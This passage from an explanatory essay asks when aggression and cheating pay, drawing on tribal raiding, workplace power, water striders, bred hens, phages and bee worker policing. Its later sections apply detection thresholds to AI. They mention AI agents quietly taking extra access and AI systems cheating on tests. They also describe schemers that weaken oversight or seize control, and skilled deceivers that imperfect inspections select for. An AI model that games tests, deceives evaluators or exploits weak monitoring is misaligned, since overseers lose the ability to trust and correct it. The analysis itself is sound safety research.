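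Waorani raiding may also have had benefits. The University of Utah describes research in which men joined raids with people who could provide marriage partners for them and their children. In-laws also seem to have pressured men to join, so a man who stayed home might have suffered in other ways.

### Cattle raiders among the Nyangatom

The Nyangatom are about 30,000 herders and farmers on the border between Ethiopia and South Sudan. They fight several neighbouring peoples, usually to capture livestock. Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, distinguish two kinds of raid. In a stealth raid, usually 4 to 25 men try to take poorly guarded animals unnoticed, and few people get hurt. A battle raid can involve hundreds of men who take livestock by force, and is much more dangerous for the attackers.

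Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men. Among the 91 younger men, raiding had no detectable link with the number of wives or children, even for the five who raided most. But older men from outside the study named 11 of the 29 elders as prolific raiders in their youth, and these 11 had more wives and children than the other elders.

The delay probably comes from how the Nyangatom pay for marriage. A groom's family must give the bride's family more than 30 cattle, and sometimes as many as 100. This bridewealth is compulsory however well the bride's family thinks of the groom, so a warrior's reputation alone won't get him a wife. He usually can't marry with the cattle he captures either. In 67% of the 36 raids with known results, all the captured animals went to the raider's paternal male relatives. In return, he gained a claim on their herds that he could use years later, or when one of them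 died.

A successful raider was therefore aggressive towards strangers but generous towards his relatives, although they often had to press him to hand over the animals. Aggression and selfishness did not go together here. If raiders had kept everything, they would have had no such claims.

But the evidence for a lifetime benefit is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the link between prolific raiding and number of wives runs from 1.06 to 12.90, and the interval for children runs from 1.01 to 2.21, where 1 would mean no link. Looking at elders also leaves out men who died young, although this matters less if most of the elders' raids were low-risk. And people might remember a man with many wives and a large herd as a great raider even if he had been an ordinary one.

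Family wealth could be another explanation. Among the younger men who raided, those who went on more raids had fathers with more wives. Glowacki and Wrangham think captured livestock may have let the fathers marry again. But a rich father could also give his son the confidence or connections to raid, and later the cattle to marry. In that case, the raiding itself might not matter.

Leaders of battle raids did not have significantly more wives or children than other elders. The estimates leaned in the leaders' favour, but with only nine leaders, they were too uncertain to show either a benefit or its absence. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that cautious theft is more beneficial than open battle.

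### What could explain the difference?

The three societies differ in several ways that could affect whether violence pays:

| | Yanomamö | Waorani | Nyangatom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Killers and other living men | Warriors who raided more or less, living and dead | Living elders who had raided more or less |
| Usual targets | Other villages | Other Waorani | Other peoples |
| Danger of reprisals | Eased by peaceful intervals | Nearly continuous | Low for stealth raiders |
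| Possible benefits | Status and captured women | Marriage ties with fellow raiders | Livestock for bridewealth |
| Result for the more violent men | More wives and children | Fewer surviving children | More wives and children |

The environmental explanation is plausible. Violence should benefit a man more when he is likely to survive it and when local customs let him turn what he wins into marriages. This explanation also fits the models of retaliation, in which aggression does badly if victims nearly always hit back hard.

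But three societies are too few to show which difference matters. The Waorani took revenge more relentlessly than the other two, but there were also fewer of them, and any other difference would fit the results equally well. All three studies were also observational, so they can't rule out that healthy, confident or well-connected men might raid more and marry more without one causing the other.

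Just as troubling, the only study that included dead warriors, the Waorani one, was also the only one to find that violent men did worse. Perhaps violence reduced men's expected number of children in all three societies, and the other two studies missed this because they counted only survivors. Or perhaps two unusually murderous men distorted the Waorani result, and violence generally helps men have more children.

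Comparing different periods within one society would be a much better test of the idea about spacing, because the people and the method would be the same. At the 2011 seminar, the Waorani team planned to separate times of intense killing from times of relative peace, and to look at different territories separately. The idea would be supported if the more aggressive warriors did well in the calmer periods and badly in the others.

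Evidence from other societies is inconclusive. Glowacki and Wrangham cite research on the Ache of Paraguay in which the children of men who had killed were more likely to survive, but they point out that it did not separate killings within the group from killings of outsiders. This could matter because killing an outsider may protect a man's neighbours, while killing one of them gives the rest a reason to get rid of him.

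### Dominance and prestige

Violence is only one way to gain high status. Researchers use the term dominance when people defer to someone because they fear him, for example because he threatens to beat them. They use the term prestige when people defer willingly because they value someone's skill, knowledge or generosity, as when they ask a good hunter for advice.

Men with higher status tend to have more children across a wide range of non-industrial societies, but that status can come from respect, as a healer's does, rather than fear. In one small Amerindian society, dominance and prestige both seem to help. The men most likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than others of their age, and so did the men with the most influence in the community, but only the influential men also lost fewer of their children.

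Which route works better may depend on the society. In *Androgen Receptor Gene Polymorphism, Aggression, and Reproduction in Tanzanian Foragers and Pastoralists* (2015), Butovskaya, Lazebny and colleagues studied 210 Hadza and 229 Datoga men. The Hadza are foragers who disapprove of aggression and prefer to walk away from a quarrel. Hadza men who hunt well or lead informally tend to have more children. Among the Datoga, who herd livestock, young men gain status by fighting well and taking risks on raids, while older men gain it through wealth, dominance and social skill. But the Datoga also fine or ostracise men who are habitually aggressive within the tribe.

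Among Hadza and Datoga men combined, those who described themselves as more aggressive had slightly more children. The standardised coefficient was 0.11, compared with 0.65 for age, so men who were one standard deviation more aggressive had about a tenth of a standard deviation more children. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) This is weak evidence that aggression itself helps. Datoga men reported more aggression than Hadza men, and Datoga men over 50 also had more children than Hadza men of that age, so the link could partly reflect other differences between the two peoples.

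### Disagreeable people at work

If nasty people are more likely to be promoted at work, their traits will be more common among managers than among new recruits, even if managers have no more children than anyone else.

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered studies for *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They measured people's personalities at American universities and then their power at work an average of about 14 years later. They published their analysis plans in advance, so they couldn't quietly choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

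Power itself can make people nastier, so researchers who measure personality and power at the same time may find many unpleasant bosses without knowing whether those bosses were unpleasant before they were promoted.

The first study had 457 participants, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second had 214 different participants, and 540 of their coworkers also rated them. Disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish, predicted almost nothing. Extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive, predicted power in both studies:

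| | First study (95% interval) | Second study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| Extraversion | 0.252 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

These are standardised coefficients too, so in the first study, people who were one standard deviation more disagreeable had, on average, 0.045 of a standard deviation more power. The intervals are consistent with a small advantage or a small disadvantage. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme, so there is no evidence here that moderate disagreeableness is best, as Chagnon suggested for violence.

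The second study also looked at how people behaved at work. Anderson and colleagues measured four kinds of behaviour that might lead to power:

| Behaviour | Example | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive | Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Political | Building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Communal | Caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 |
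| Competent | Being very effective at the job | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimate these effects at about +0.11 and −0.16, so they roughly cancel out. The links between disagreeableness and the other two behaviours were too weak to distinguish from zero. Extraverts did more of all four behaviours.

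This explanation is plausible, but less certain than the main result. People rated behaviour and power at the same time, so power may have caused some of the behaviour. Intimidating people is easier if you can fire them, and influential people may make alliances more easily. Coworkers who admire a powerful colleague may also rate her as kinder and more competent than she is.

In both studies, participants rated how aggressive, harsh, selfish and suspicious their organisations were, and this culture made no statistically significant difference to how well disagreeableness predicted power. That is awkward for the view that nasty people do well wherever nastiness is normal, because disagreeableness should then have predicted power better in combative workplaces.

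That counts against the simplest explanation based on context, though it doesn't rule out every version. In the first study, the estimated coefficient for disagreeableness was about 0.12 in a workplace one standard deviation more combative than average, and about −0.02 in one that was one standard deviation less combative. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance, and the second study found a smaller one. Few of the workplaces were extreme. A combativeness score one standard deviation above average was about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

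It is also unclear how a bully would fare in a combative workplace. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks do worse as they become more common. A combative office may tolerate a bully who would get into trouble elsewhere, but it probably also contains more people who will fight back. The two effects could offset each other, though Anderson and colleagues didn't test this.

The participants had all attended American universities, many of them elite, so the results may not apply to a street gang or a family firm in another country. The first study also excluded anyone working in an organisation with fewer than five employees, where a domineering founder might not have a boss to please. Anderson and colleagues studied how people gain power but did not test whether disagreeable people are better or worse at keeping it.

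Within those limits, the studies offer little evidence that jerks have an advantage, but they also don't show that workplaces weed them out. Disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as agreeable people did, even though they can do great harm once there.

The studies also don't show that power-seeking fails. Disagreeableness is a mixture of selfishness, aggression and manipulation, and someone can have all three without much ambition. Political behaviour is closer to power-seeking, and it had the strongest correlation with power of the four. A manager who cultivates influential friends may seek power much more effectively than one who shouts at his staff.

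## What happens when aggression uses up or drives away the resource?

The studies of warriors and managers compared aggressive people with others around them, and such comparisons can miss harm to everyone nearby. If a few herders graze too many cows on a shared pasture, they get more milk than their neighbours for a while, but the grass gets worse for everybody. Each herder gains by adding a cow, because he keeps all of its milk and bears only part of the damage, so the herders ruin the pasture even though none of them wants to. Garrett Hardin made this example famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

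If ruined pastures support few herders, overgrazing could be the winning strategy on every pasture and still become rarer overall.

### Winning in every group and losing overall

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100. Grabbers always leave 20% more offspring than prudent members of the same group, but everyone leaves fewer offspring where grabbers are common:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
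|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent members | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Grabbers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Offspring per prudent member | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Offspring per grabber | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| Prudent offspring | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Grabber offspring | 72 | 96 | 168 |
| Prudent share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Prudent share after | 77% | 17% | 61% |

The prudent share falls in both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because group 1 produces 312 of the 428 offspring and most of those are prudent. If the shares inside each group had stayed the same, group 1's extra offspring would have raised the overall prudent share by 14 points, to 64%. The grabbers' advantage inside the groups reduces that rise by 3 points. Biologists call the 14-point rise between-group selection and the 3-point loss within-group selection.

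### What keeps the groups different?

The prudent members' gain won't last unless something keeps renewing the differences between groups. If the two groups never mix, the ratio of prudent members to grabbers in group 1 starts at 4 and falls by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations, only 39% of group 1 is prudent, and nearly the whole population belongs to group 1. If everyone instead mixes and forms two new groups that are each 61% prudent, neither group out-produces the other, and the prudent share falls to 56% in the next generation.

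Small groups can solve this problem by chance. Suppose a prudent member leaves (1 + 10x)/3 offspring, where x is the prudent share of its group, and a grabber leaves 1.2 times as many, which matches the numbers in the table. Each generation, everyone mixes and joins a new group at random. When half the population is prudent, prudent members average 2.4 offspring and grabbers 1.9 in groups of four. In groups of 100, prudent members average 2.0 and grabbers 2.4. Prudent members do better only in groups of nine or fewer. A grabber in a group of four is a quarter of the group, so it suffers much of the damage it does, whereas in a group of 100 nearly all the damage falls on others.

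Relatives can also stay together, or a few founders can settle a place that has become empty. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selection between groups is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related, they rarely exchange migrants, and failed groups die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is rare. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* points out that dispersal and resettlement must also happen often enough that selfish mutants don't have time to take over.

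Movement between groups has a less predictable effect. Random movement tends to make groups more alike, but animals often move because of who their neighbours are, which can make groups more different.

### Water striders

Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams, aggressive males chase females, jump on them and try to mate despite their struggles. Females respond by climbing out of the water or moving elsewhere, where they feed less and are unavailable to every male, including nonaggressive ones. *Aggressive Mating as a Tragedy of the Commons in the Water Strider* (2009) reports that hyperaggressive males did better than nonaggressive males in the same group, but groups of nonaggressive males were three times as fit as groups of hyperaggressive males.

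In *Population Structure Mediates Sexual Conflict in Water Striders*, Eldakar, Dlugos and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when live water striders can leave their group. Selection strongly favoured aggressive males in isolated groups, but not when striders could move freely among several groups. Females gathered around the less aggressive males, leaving the more aggressive ones mostly with other males. The aggressive males moved too, but not enough to cancel the effect of the females' choices. Their situation resembled that of the hosts without visitors in the model of avoiding bullies.

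The 2009 experiment measured only matings, because it is hard to say which group affected a female's eggs when she has visited several. Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, therefore used closed pools. They scored how aggressive wild-caught males were, then put 30 males and 30 females into six pools, with five of each sex in each pool. Three pools got milder males on average and three got more aggressive ones. For three weeks, Eldakar and Gallup recorded matings and eggs, and measured how many eggs hatched and how many nymphs (young striders) survived:

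| | Three low-aggression pools | Three high-aggression pools |
|---|---|---|
| Matings | 46 | 30 |
| Eggs laid | 1,058 | 1,069 |
| Eggs that hatched | 80% | 57% |
| Nymphs that survived | 15% | 8% |
| Projected adults | 102.1 | 32.3 |

The projection multiplies eggs by hatching success and nymph survival. Wild females vary a lot in how many eggs they lay, so Eldakar and Gallup first adjusted the counts to give every pool the same number in week one. After that, egg-laying fell by 40% in the aggressive pools and 6% in the milder ones. Each set of three pools started with 30 adults, and the aggressive set was on course to do little more than replace them.

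To estimate each male's fitness, the researchers multiplied his share of the matings in his pool by the pool's projected output. They then used a regression to separate the effect of his own aggression from the effect of his pool's average. His own aggression raised his fitness (β = 0.393), and his pool's average lowered it (β = −0.485). Both coefficients are standardised, like those in the studies of power at work. A male who got a fifth of the matings in a typical mild pool could expect to father about 7 of its 34 projected adults. A male in a typical aggressive pool, with 11 projected adults, would have needed 63% of the matings to do as well. Across all six pools, males of intermediate aggression had the highest fitness, so the experiment doesn't suggest that the gentlest males always do best.

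The evidence is weaker than the threefold difference makes it look. Nymph survival contributes most to that difference, but only 20 of 135 nymphs survived in the mild pools and 11 of 135 in the aggressive ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.074). The regression counts 30 males as separate cases, although there were only six pool averages, so its result for pools (p = 0.015) probably overstates the certainty. Eldakar and Gallup also projected the next generation rather than raising it. The direction of the result is more believable because it agrees with the 2009 experiments, but its size is very uncertain.

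Eldakar, Dlugos and colleagues (2010), in *Population Structure Influences Sexual Conflict in Wild Populations of Water Striders*, compared streams in southern Arizona. In a stream that flows all year, about 22% of marked striders changed pools within two days. In two streams that shrink to separate or barely connected pools during the mating season, only about 1.5% did. Males were much more aggressive in the flowing stream, the opposite of what we would expect if freedom to leave always held aggression back.

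Eldakar and colleagues had predicted this. When pools are cut off during mating and the survivors mix later, an aggressive male can't escape the damage he does, and his pool contributes few offspring to the next generation. In a flowing stream, females can leave him, but he can also follow them or move to a pool he hasn't disrupted. They found that males who changed pools were more aggressive than males who stayed. So freedom to leave helps the victims most when the aggressors can't easily follow them.

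That explanation fits the laboratory results, but the comparison of aggression involved only one stream of each kind, because too few striders in the third stream were mating. Any other difference between the two streams, such as their predators, might explain the result. The males may also not differ genetically, since males readily adjust to their surroundings. The first 2009 study found that all males become nonaggressive around predatory fish, although neither of these streams had such fish.

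### Choosing hens by the cage

When several hens share a cage, the one that lays the most eggs may owe some of her success to pecking the others or keeping them from the food. If a farmer breeds from her to get more eggs, her daughters may do the same to each other.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, bred from whole cages instead. He housed each father's offspring together and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of the drop had happened by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens lived longer.

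Geneticists attribute results like this to social genetic effects, in which one animal's genes affect the survival or growth of others. Choosing the best cage takes into account how each animal affects its cage-mates, which choosing the best individual ignores. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes earlier experiments in which Michael Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selection worked in both directions only when he chose whole groups rather than individuals.

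The hens are the clearest case of harmful competition losing when selection acts on groups, but Muir created the conditions for that result. He decided which hens lived together, kept them from changing cages and discarded whole families. A farmer who bred from the best layer in each cage could have produced more aggressive hens in the same building. The experiment doesn't show how often similar conditions occur without a breeder.

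### When a virus runs out of hosts

Viruses that infect bacteria, known as phages, face a simpler version of the problem. Phage λ can immediately burst its host to release new viruses, or it can stay latent inside the host and get copied whenever the bacterium divides. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes experimental epidemics in well-mixed cultures. The strains more harmful to their hosts spread early on, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful. As more bacteria became infected, selection began to favour latent strains.

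This is probably because a virus that bursts its host destroys the host it already has, which benefits the virus only if its offspring can find new ones. A scarcity of hosts therefore hurts the fast strain more than the latent strain, and restraint can win even when the population isn't divided into separate groups. On Hardin's pasture, by contrast, poor grass harms the careful herder's cows as much as the greedy herder's, so the greedy herder keeps his advantage.

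Separation can also favour restraint. When all the phages are mixed, the fastest-growing strain wins because it uses up the hosts before its rivals can. If phages can reach only nearby hosts, a fast strain soon surrounds itself with hosts that are already infected or dead. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* calls this "self-shading". A slower strain leaves more healthy hosts around it and can keep spreading. According to *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations*, theory mostly predicts milder pathogens where movement is restricted, and experiments with phages support this.

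But some differences between places favour aggression instead. In the model in *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, random variation between local host populations always favours more virulent pathogens, whether the populations differ in how quickly hosts move, breed or lose immunity, or in how many hosts an area can support. These are differences between the hosts, whereas the two groups in the table differed in how many grabbers they contained. Differences between places favour prudence when a place does badly because of its own grabbers, which needn't be true of places that are poorer or more isolated.

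### Evolutionary suicide

Overexploitation doesn't always correct itself. Selection can keep favouring individuals that overexploit their food supply until the population collapses, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

If group 1 in the example stays isolated and follows the formula (1 + 10x)/3, it starts shrinking after 17 generations, no matter how large it has grown. Grabbers eventually replace all the prudent members. Each grabber then leaves 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4 offspring, so the group loses 60% of its members every generation. In every generation, including the last, a grabber leaves 20% more offspring than a prudent member would.

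*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* finds the same process in a model of soil microbes. The microbes release enzymes that break down dead matter into dissolved food, which any microbe nearby can absorb. A mutant that spends a fraction φ′ of its resources on enzymes grows at the rate

(1 − φ′) · F(d) − m

where d is the amount of dissolved food, F(d) is how fast a microbe could grow on it if it made no enzymes, and m is the death rate. In a large population, one mutant hardly changes d. Raising φ′ therefore costs it growth at the rate F(d) and brings it nothing that its neighbours don't also get. Since F(d) is positive whenever there is any food, selection in a single isolated site always favours spending less. Enzyme production falls until there is too little food to sustain the population, and it goes extinct.

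A resource limit alone does not protect restraint, because a shortage reduces F(d), which weakens selection against enzyme producers but never reverses it. Extinction may also come with little warning. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes models in which a predator's diet evolves gradually until it crosses a threshold, after which the population declines toward extinction. In other cases, the predator's evolution allows a competing species to invade, and the predator then dies out.

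Several things can stop the process. In a small population, chance may eliminate the cheats before they spread. Fighting may also become less worthwhile as numbers fall, because a male uses his own energy to drive off rivals and gains less from it when few are left. Selection could then turn against aggression before the population disappears. Unclaimed resources nearby can postpone a collapse until they run out.

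It is unclear how often evolutionary suicide happens outside models. It occurs in many kinds of ecological model, but researchers who work with living organisms have given it little attention. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists possible cases, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. Selection may favour these traits in individuals even though they could make a species more likely to go extinct. None of these is a case of aggression. Survivorship bias also hides any populations that have destroyed themselves this way.

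### Is this group selection?

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to describe such cases as group selection. Before the mid-1960s, they often explained restraint, such as that of snakes and deer in fights, by the good of the species. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* gives another example, the idea that a species breeds less because food will be scarce later. George Williams attacked such explanations in an influential book in 1966, and the theories that replaced them concentrated on genes and individuals. Maynard Smith and Price treat adaptation for the group as a rare exception. *The Meaning of Death*, which discusses why single-celled parasites sometimes kill themselves, does the same, on the grounds that competition between individuals usually destroys any cooperation that has built up.

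Critics can also describe the two-group example without mentioning selection between groups. Across the whole population, prudent individuals average 2.6 offspring and grabbers 1.68, so prudence is the fitter trait. The groups matter because most prudent individuals have prudent neighbours, and neighbours are part of the selecting environment. Eldakar and colleagues accept this way of counting in their field study, but they argue that someone who looked only inside the groups would predict the wrong result.

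Muir's hens can also be described as a case of kin selection, in which a gene spreads by helping relatives that are likely to carry copies of it. The hens in a cage had the same father, and Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, say that the selection used "kin's group performance". A gene that made a hen less likely to peck would have protected her sisters, many of whom also carried it. Wade's beetles fit this description less easily, since he formed his groups at random. In many models, though, kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent, so choosing between them doesn't change the prediction.

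The choice of method can matter more when researchers measure selection in real populations. The split into 14 points and 3 points in the two-group example follows the Price equation, which can find selection between groups even where no animal affects any other. For example, a wood full of well-camouflaged moths will produce more moths than a wood full of conspicuous ones, but only because each camouflaged moth is safer. For this reason, Eldakar and Gallup used contextual analysis, which tests whether the group's average still predicts an individual's fitness after accounting for the individual's own trait. The average still predicted fitness among the striders, which it wouldn't among the moths.

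The factual disagreement is about how often selection between groups outweighs selection within them. Laboratory experiments show that it can, but the experimenters usually decided how to form the groups. There is much less evidence from nature. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025) reports that little is still known about how selection on individuals' social behaviour compares with selection on the social structure of their groups.

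## What does monitoring select for?

Muir didn't need to know which hen had pecked which, because he kept or rejected whole families. Anyone who wants to select among individuals has to find out what each one did. Monitoring means observing behaviour and using those observations to penalise agents or decide which ones to keep.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a shop clerk who steals gains g if nobody notices and loses L if someone catches him. If the chance of being caught is p, a theft is worth

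(1 − p)g − pL = g − p(g + L)

on average. This is positive only if p is below g/(g + L). With g = 2 and L = 18, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. If the shop catches 5% of thefts, each is worth 1 on average, and if it catches 20%, each costs the thief 2. The AI agents that quietly took extra access follow the same formula, with g = 0.2 and L = 1, which is why their tipping point was one in six.

The probability of being caught, p, has to count only thefts that are punished. If auditors notice half of all thefts but the manager acts on only one report in ten, p is 5% and stealing is profitable.

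False accusations also help thieves. If the shop wrongly punishes honest clerks 5% of the time, honest clerks lose 0.9 on average, and theft is the better choice until the detection rate reaches 14.5%. If the shop punished honest clerks as often as thieves, theft would always be the better choice.

An average detection rate can also be misleading. If the shop catches 30% of thefts at the front counter and 2% in the storeroom, the average of 16% looks high enough to make theft unprofitable. A clerk who steals equally in both places does lose an average of 1.2 per theft. But a clerk who steals only in the storeroom gains an average of 1.6 per theft, which is more than an honest clerk gets. He may not have planned to avoid the front counter, since he might never work there.

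Monitoring selects against behaviour that someone observes and penalises, which may be only part of the behaviour that the monitors want to stop. It affects motives only through behaviour. One clerk may leave the till alone because he is honest, another because he is afraid of the camera, and a third because stealing has never occurred to him. The shop will keep all three, just as a population at peace keeps both doves and retaliators, but the clerk who fears the camera may start stealing if it breaks.

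### Bees that eat each other's eggs

Honeybees have had effective monitoring for a very long time. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, compared with 0.25 to a son of the queen, so she has something to gain by laying. But laying workers do less of the colony's work. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate that if nobody interfered, the share of workers laying eggs in a large colony would settle at

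(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the relatedness between workers. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so many workers are half-sisters and r is only about 0.3. The formula then gives 54%. In real colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers lay.

The main reason seems to be that workers eat each other's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, cite estimates that workers lay about 7% of male eggs but produce only 0.1% of adult males, which implies that about 99% of their eggs get eaten. Policing also benefits the worker that does it. Because the colony has so many fathers, she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so removing another worker's egg helps spread her own genes. People who have to expel a dominator often lack such an incentive.

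Wenseleers and colleagues also worked out how effective the policing must be to make laying pointless. Let n be the number of workers and q the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. No worker gains by laying once the survival of workers' eggs, relative to the queen's, falls below

(1 + 4r)q/n

For honeybees, with r = 0.3, q = 25 and n = 35,000, this is about 0.16%, so the police must destroy more than 99.8% of the eggs. For the European hornet, which has much smaller colonies, the figure is 97.7%.

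These thresholds are far higher than the clerk's 10% because the penalty is so small. The police eat the egg but leave the honeybee worker unharmed, so she loses only her share of the benefit from her own work, which is about one 35,000th of the colony's work. L is therefore tiny compared with g, so g/(g + L) is close to 1.

If policing is effective enough, selection favours workers that don't try to lay at all, which Wenseleers and colleagues call acquiescence. The honeybee numbers don't quite fit this. If policing destroys 99% of workers' eggs, the roughly 1% that survive are still several times more than the 0.16% that would make laying pointless. The estimates are rough, so policing may be more effective than estimated. Otherwise, something else must also be restraining the workers.

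Comparisons between species support the basic idea. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, studied the honeybee and nine species of wasp, and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Close kinship can't easily explain this, because while the queen was alive, workers were more likely to lay in species with closer family ties, according to Milius's report on the study in *Science News*.

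Ten species is a small sample, but there is also evidence from within a single species. When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay eggs. The end of policing may not be the only reason, because the colony is also dying and can produce only a last batch of males. Even so, the workers clearly can still lay eggs and will do so when conditions change. In some ants and other bees, workers have lost their ovaries entirely, though nobody knows whether policing caused this.

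Stingless bees show why a penalty has to fall on the right individuals. In the genus *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't use food to control who becomes a queen. Between 5% and 14% of females become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus. Killing them doesn't end the overproduction, because the colony occasionally needs a new queen and each candidate has about the same chance of being spared.

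In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, normal queens develop in special large cells, and a female who becomes a queen in a worker's cell is noticeably small. Workers selectively kill these small queens, so a small queen's survival rate is less than 5% of a normal queen's. Only 0.6% of females in worker cells become queens. Small queens also lay fewer eggs, so the killing may not fully explain why so few females in worker cells become queens.

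Policing also favours any worker that can avoid it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe Asian honeybees that lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where nobody is policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen, who does the policing in their species. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that policing workers leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's.

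According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, descendants of a single worker Cape bee have spread across about 275,000 square kilometres of South Africa. They enter colonies of another subspecies and behave like queens. The host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. Thousands of colonies have died this way every year since 1990.

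Such cheating is harder for some species than for others. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* points out that in the common wasp, one hormone seems to control both fertility and the chemicals that mark a queen's eggs. A worker who made her eggs smell like a queen's might therefore start to smell fertile herself, and the other workers could notice.

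### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motives an AI will develop when training rewards high-scoring behaviour. In this model, a "cognitive pattern" is anything inside an AI that drives its actions, such as a goal or a rule of thumb. The model predicts that training will select a pattern to the extent that the actions it prompts give it influence in deployment, when people are using the AI for real work.

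The model uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from an action to its possible consequences. For an AI that writes software, a simplified version has five steps:

1. The AI writes code that passes the tests, or says something that pleases the user.
2. The scoring system gives it a high reward.
3. Training strengthens the pattern that prompted the action, so the pattern has influence in deployment.
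4. Influence in deployment may bring long-term power.
5. Long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal.

A motive can be fit while aiming at any of these steps. The model groups the fit motives into three families:

| Family | What the AI is after | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Kludges | A mixture of things that tended to earn reward in training, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Keep doing those things, whether or not they still help |
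| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence in deployment for its own sake | Find new ways to get it, including manipulation |
| Schemers | Long-term power, for the sake of some further goal | Weaken human oversight or try to take control |

Suppose a careless scoring system gives full marks to a program that contains the expected test answers and computes nothing. A kludge might write in the answers out of habit, a fitness-seeker would do it for the reward, and a schemer would do it to get through training with its goals intact. All three will use this cheat and get the same reward if it earns the highest score, and all three will stop if the developer starts penalising it.

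Training therefore can't favour one family of motives over another unless it includes situations in which they lead to different behaviour. Otherwise, something else must determine which motive the AI ends up with, such as what the AI was like before this stage of training.

This matters for interpreting AI systems that cheat on tests, as current ones often do. A kludge would cheat too, though people tend to treat cheating as evidence that an AI wants reward. A kludge is also less dangerous in a more capable AI, because habits suited to training are unlikely to add up to a competent plan for something new. An AI that wanted reward could look for ways to get it that its developers had never considered.

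The model's author thinks it is useful for predicting AI motives in the short to medium term, but later stressed that it leaves out reflection. An AI might think about what it wants and change its mind, and this could become the main influence on its motives. Culture could also matter, as it does for people, whose motives come from much more than selection among their distant ancestors. If AI systems can remember more and communicate with each other better, their motives may keep changing in deployment, so even a perfect reading of an AI's motives at the end of training could go out of date.

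### Selecting the designers of the next generation

In Harris's model of self-designing AI, humans give more computing power to the successors of fitter programs. Fitness doesn't necessarily rise, however, because a fit program may write poor successors.

If programs only made exact copies of themselves, their average fitness could never fall. In each generation, it would rise by the variance in fitness divided by the average, a result known as Fisher's theorem. For example, suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

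When programs design their successors, the calculation also has to include the average difference in fitness between successors and their parents. If the programs with a fitness of 3 write successors with a fitness of only 1, each successor is 2 points less fit than its parent. These successors make up three quarters of the next generation, so the average falls by 1.5, to 1, even though the humans favored the best programs.

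Locked copies can push fitness towards its maximum, but this helps humans only if fitness measures what they care about. It doesn't measure only that if programs also gain fitness by fooling their evaluators. If usefulness can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, then as the population's average fitness approaches 13, both usefulness and deception approach their maximum, even if nobody wants deceptive programs.

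The result depends on whether deception adds to fitness, and so on whether the detection rate is below the threshold. With the clerk's gains and losses, deception would add to fitness at a detection rate of 5% but not at 20%. Good evaluators could therefore turn selection against deception. But programs can differ in how easy they are to catch. An inspection that catches 20% of clumsy deceivers and 5% of skilled ones will select against the clumsy ones and in favour of the skilled ones.

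Harris also assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, selection might favour less deception, but if the same skills served both, the problem could be worse.

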